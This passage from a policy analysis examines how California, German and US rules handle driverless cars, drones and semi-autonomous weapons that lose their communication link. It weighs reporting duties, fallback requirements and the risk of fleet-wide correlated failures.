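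The Blue Cut report is unusual because it also counts faults that did not cause a significant loss of solar power. The fire produced 15 short circuits that day, and only four led to such a loss. This proportion is uncertain, partly because monitoring every four seconds can miss a brief interruption. In addition, about 400 megawatts of solar power stayed off after the first event, reportedly on the grid operator's orders, so it could not fail again in the later ones. Once the utility and the grid operator knew what to look for, they identified seven more significant solar losses by May 2017.

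## What regulators require when the link is lost

Until recently, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, learned about stuck cars only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing. The state now requires companies to report such cars and has given their remote staff new duties in emergencies. These rules indicate what a regulator expects a central operator to be able to do, but they don't prove that the operator can do it.

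The duties come mainly from a 2024 law, AB 1777, and the DMV regulations that implement it. The law, which has applied since 1 July 2026, sets out companies' duties to police, firefighters and dispatchers. The regulations, adopted on 28 April 2026, add requirements for permits, remote staff and reporting.

### What a company must say about a failed link

California's earlier rules for commercial service required a communication link between the car and its remote operator, if it had one. The clause that replaced this, in the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also deals with the link's failure. A company must certify that it continuously monitors each car and its link, and that it uses a redundant communications network to do so. It must also describe:

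- how it monitors the link, and which data it uses
- which backups and onboard capabilities are in place if the link is lost or degraded
- what its staff do after a car reaches a minimal risk condition, including when a network failure was the cause.

The clause requires a company to describe its fallback but does not prescribe one. One company could have its cars finish their trips without a link, while another could have them pull over after three seconds. This freedom makes sense because the best waiting time depends on the street and traffic. The DMV can also refuse a permit if it finds the cars pose an unreasonable risk. But the safety of a disconnected car then depends on how well the DMV's reviewers can judge a written description.

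"Redundant" could also mean several things. Two mobile connections under separate contracts will both fail if they share a mast and it goes down, and neither helps when the company's own server fails, as Cruise's did. A reviewer would need to ask which single failures could disable both connections.

The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the same clause for driverless tests. It also defines the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. For driverless cars, the safety case must give the average and maximum delay between car and remote assistant, and describe how the company tested that its operations can cope with them. This is progress, because some companies had refused to give a senator's office any figures for delay. However, companies can ask the DMV to keep confidential business information from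 the public, and a maximum delay is of limited use unless the company also states how many messages never arrived.

A separate clause covers failures of the driving system that would endanger people. For these, the company must describe how the car would come to a complete stop, at a safe distance from moving traffic where practicable. A lost link may not count as such a failure, because the car may still be driving well.

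Remote assistants must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop "in its current travel path" and keep it there. This is useful if the car is about to drive over a fire hose, but in the fast lane of a motorway it would create the hazard that a good fallback is meant to avoid. The regulation lets the assistant decide when to stop a car this way.

### Duties that need a working link

AB 1777 gives remote staff considerable responsibility, but the text on the legal website FindLaw has no provision for a car that has lost contact. Most of the duties the bill imposes become difficult or impossible to carry out for such a car.

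| Duty under AB 1777 | What happens if the car has lost its link |
|---|---|
| Continuously monitor the status of every car | The centre has only the last status it received |
| Answer emergency officials' telephone calls within 30 seconds | Staff can answer, but may not know where the car is |
| Let officials near the car reach remote staff by voice within 30 seconds | The call fails if the device in the car uses the same link |
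| Be able to immobilise the car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it | Remote staff cannot send the command |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes | The company can send the order, but the car does not receive it |
| Give police and firefighters access to an override inside the car | This still works, if the car has one |

Of these, only the override inside the car can stop or move it without help from the centre, and the act does not require every car to have one. The DMV's regulations partly fill this gap by requiring each company to publish a plan that explains how first responders can remove a car from the road, either on their own or with remote staff. In an outage, firefighters can rely only on the first method, so they need to practise it beforehand.

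The act exempts most trucks of 10,001 pounds or more from the requirements to have the voice device and to give access to an override. A disconnected truck is therefore likely to be harder to move than a car, and it blocks more of the road.

If Waymo had met the 30-second rule for answering calls during the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers would have waited at most 15 and a half minutes in total over their 31 calls, instead of more than an hour. But a company could meet the deadline by hiring more people to answer the telephone while its cars stay where they are, waiting for remote assistants. The regulations require a company to describe how it decides how many assistants must be available at a given time, but they set no minimum number.

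### An order sent is not an area cleared

An emergency official can send a company a message identifying an area by address, coordinates or another customary description. Within two minutes, the company must "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid that area. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.7 kilometres in two minutes, so some cars may enter the area before the company has to send anything.

The deadline applies to sending the order, not to clearing the area. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that the draft regulations went beyond the act. The DMV agreed and changed its definition of an avoidance area to match the act's wording.

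The DMV's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes a stricter rule under which cars inside the area must leave, no others may enter, and violations could lead to restrictions on a permit or its suspension. Suppose a company sends its order after 90 seconds, but a car without a link drives into the area five minutes later. The company has met the act's deadline, but the order has failed to keep the car away from the firefighters. The DMV could still restrict the company's permit if it found that the car's operation posed an unreasonable risk.

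Like the technician waiting to enter a robot's aisle, the firefighters should not assume the street is clear just because somebody has sent an order. The company could help by telling them how many cars in or near the area have confirmed the order, and the last reported positions of the others. Neither the act nor the DMV's avoidance-area clause requires this.

A lease could also protect the area from cars that never confirm. Each car could carry a list of closed areas and lose its permission to enter a new neighbourhood once the list was more than five minutes old. A disconnected car might still enter a closed street during those five minutes, but not afterwards. But a citywide network failure would stop every car from entering a new neighbourhood at about the same time, so the cars would need places to wait.

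These messages also create a security risk. The act allows officials to use "commonly available communication methods", and someone who forged a message could send a whole fleet away from a district. The regulations require companies to defend their cars against false control commands, but that defense would not stop a forged message that deceived the company's staff into sending a genuine command. When an official asks to start using the system, the company has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. That would be a good time to agree on how to verify the sender.

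### Which stopped cars the reports count

The new monthly reports cover *vehicle immobilisations*. According to the California State Assembly paper, these occur when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or to drive it, in person or remotely.

This definition excludes many relevant stops. Most of Waymo's 1,593 stoppages in the San Francisco blackout ended with the car driving on by itself, so fewer than 64 would probably count. But the form has an option for cars that a remote assistant moved by command, so companies may interpret the definition differently. The Public Utilities Commission's two-minute count better shows how long cars wait for help.

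For each immobilisation, the company must report the time, the coordinates, how long the car stood, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. It must also report whether several of its cars were immobilised at once and blocked a lane within 50 metres of each other. The last item would identify a cluster of cars at one junction, but if a server failed and 100 cars stopped in 100 different streets, the answer could be "no" for every car.

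The DMV could still discover such a failure by comparing the times and places in the individual reports, but not quickly, because companies report each month's events in the middle of the next month. If a fleet stopped on 1 October, the report would be due in mid-November. The reporting duty began only 120 days after the regulations took effect. If they took effect on the day they were adopted, the duty began on 26 August 2026, so there is little data yet.

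The details that the California DMV requires about an immobilised driverless car don't include the cause. A separate report on driving-system failures does list "loss of communication" as a cause, but it covers only occasions when a test driver in the car took over, which excludes driverless cars. The two reports could therefore show that links fail in cars with a test driver and that driverless cars get stuck, without showing whether lost links are the reason they get stuck. The DMV can request more information about an incident, but it first has to suspect that a lost link was involved.

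The DMV does have better means of responding to what it finds. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when it wanted Cruise to halve its fleet in 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary reduction. It can now limit how many cars operate in an area, what hours they run, or what weather they drive in. A smaller fleet is a crude but effective protection against correlated failure, because fewer cars can stop at once.

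### The law signed in September 2026

California's governor has since signed another act, SB 1246. The state formally recorded it as law on 30 September, according to *SB 1246* (2026), a page on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy. Versions from before the final votes included several provisions on large failures, but the signed act may differ.

An earlier version, which CalMatters summarises, required companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they might have at once. This would prevent a bottleneck in a company's own connections, but it would not add staff to respond to the cars or restore power to a mobile mast.

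*Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*, from the office of the bill's author, lists a duty to tell local authorities where cars are, and in what condition, during a system-wide failure. Firefighters would find this useful, but a company that has lost contact with its whole fleet doesn't have the information. It could send each car's last known position and when it was recorded. A car that pulls over within a minute of losing contact will be close to that position, but one that keeps driving for half an hour could be almost anywhere in the city.

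The May 2026 version also set time limits for removing an obstruction, according to a California State Assembly analysis. With some exceptions, the company had five minutes if the car could still drive and 30 minutes if it needed a tow truck or field staff. These limits ran from detection, which in an outage may not happen until someone telephones the centre.

The 30-minute limit would also be expensive to meet in a large failure. If a crew needs 20 minutes to reach and remove one car, it can clear only one within the limit, so 60 stranded cars would require about 60 crews. A company probably wouldn't keep that many on duty for an event that may happen once a year. Making the cars leave the traffic lanes by themselves would be cheaper.

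The same version required every commercial driverless vehicle to have a manual override that let trained people at the scene disable the vehicle, put it in neutral and turn it off. If the signed act kept this requirement, it is probably the most valuable one for an outage, because it drops the qualifier "if equipped" from the one duty that works without a link.

### Rules that prescribe the fallback

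Germany's 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act requires an autonomous vehicle to put itself into a minimal risk condition if its radio link breaks or someone gains unauthorised access to it. The law also requires that a human supervisor be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time.

This is clearer than California's request for a description, but it gives a car less freedom to finish its trip when it could do so safely. The clause also sets no grace period, so engineers and authorities still have to decide how long a signal must be missing before the link counts as broken. In a citywide network failure, every car that depended on the network would have to stop at once.

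An aircraft can't just stop when it loses its link, but Part 107, the American rule for small drones, does not prescribe a particular fallback. The pilot must check before take-off that the control links work, and must ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if control is lost for any reason. A pilot could meet this second requirement by programming a return route or by flying over an empty field. The rule also normally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight and to fly only one at a time. These restrictions limit how far a disconnected drone is likely to travel unnoticed and how many drones can fail together, but a company that flies 50 drones beyond the horizon operates without them.

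US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, prohibits semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and engaging new targets by themselves when communications are degraded or lost. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that a human operator has selected.

The clause prevents an outage from expanding the weapon's authority, but it does not require the weapon to abandon a target an operator has already selected. If civilians arrive after the link fails, an order to call off the attack may not get through. A time limit on each selection would reduce this danger in the same way as a lease, though an enemy could then make the weapon abandon a legitimate attack by jamming the link.

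### Three questions for each rule

| Rule | Must the agent be safe without the centre? | Must a person be able to intervene remotely? | Does it require a test of fleet-wide link failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1777 | It sets no requirement for an outage | Yes | No |
| California's regulations of April 2026 | The company must describe its backups and onboard capabilities | Yes | Not in the clauses on link loss |
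| German law of 2021 | Yes, by reaching a minimal risk condition | Yes | Not in the clause on link loss |
| US rule for small drones | Yes, it must pose no undue hazard | Yes | No, and a pilot normally flies only one drone |
| US weapons directive | It must not select and engage new targets | An operator must select the targets | Not in the clause on lost communications |

These rules cover intervention much more thoroughly than correlated failure, in which many cars lose contact at once. A car that pulls over correctly when it alone loses contact may have nowhere to stop when 30 others are trying to use the same kerb. The gap is understandable, since a single blocked ambulance is easier to picture than a failed server, and testing one car is cheaper than testing 100.

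California's safety case requirement comes closest to addressing this. The company must describe how it tests its incident response plans, for example through simulations, practice runs or tabletop exercises. A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency, can show whether they know whom to call, but not where the cars will stop.

A physical test could be limited to one district. On a quiet night, a company could cut the links to 20 cars there, with a safety driver in each, and measure how long they take to leave the traffic lanes. It could repeat the test with 50 cars, then with the traffic signals switched off. The DMV can already limit how many cars a company operates in an area, and could base that limit on the largest test the company has passed.
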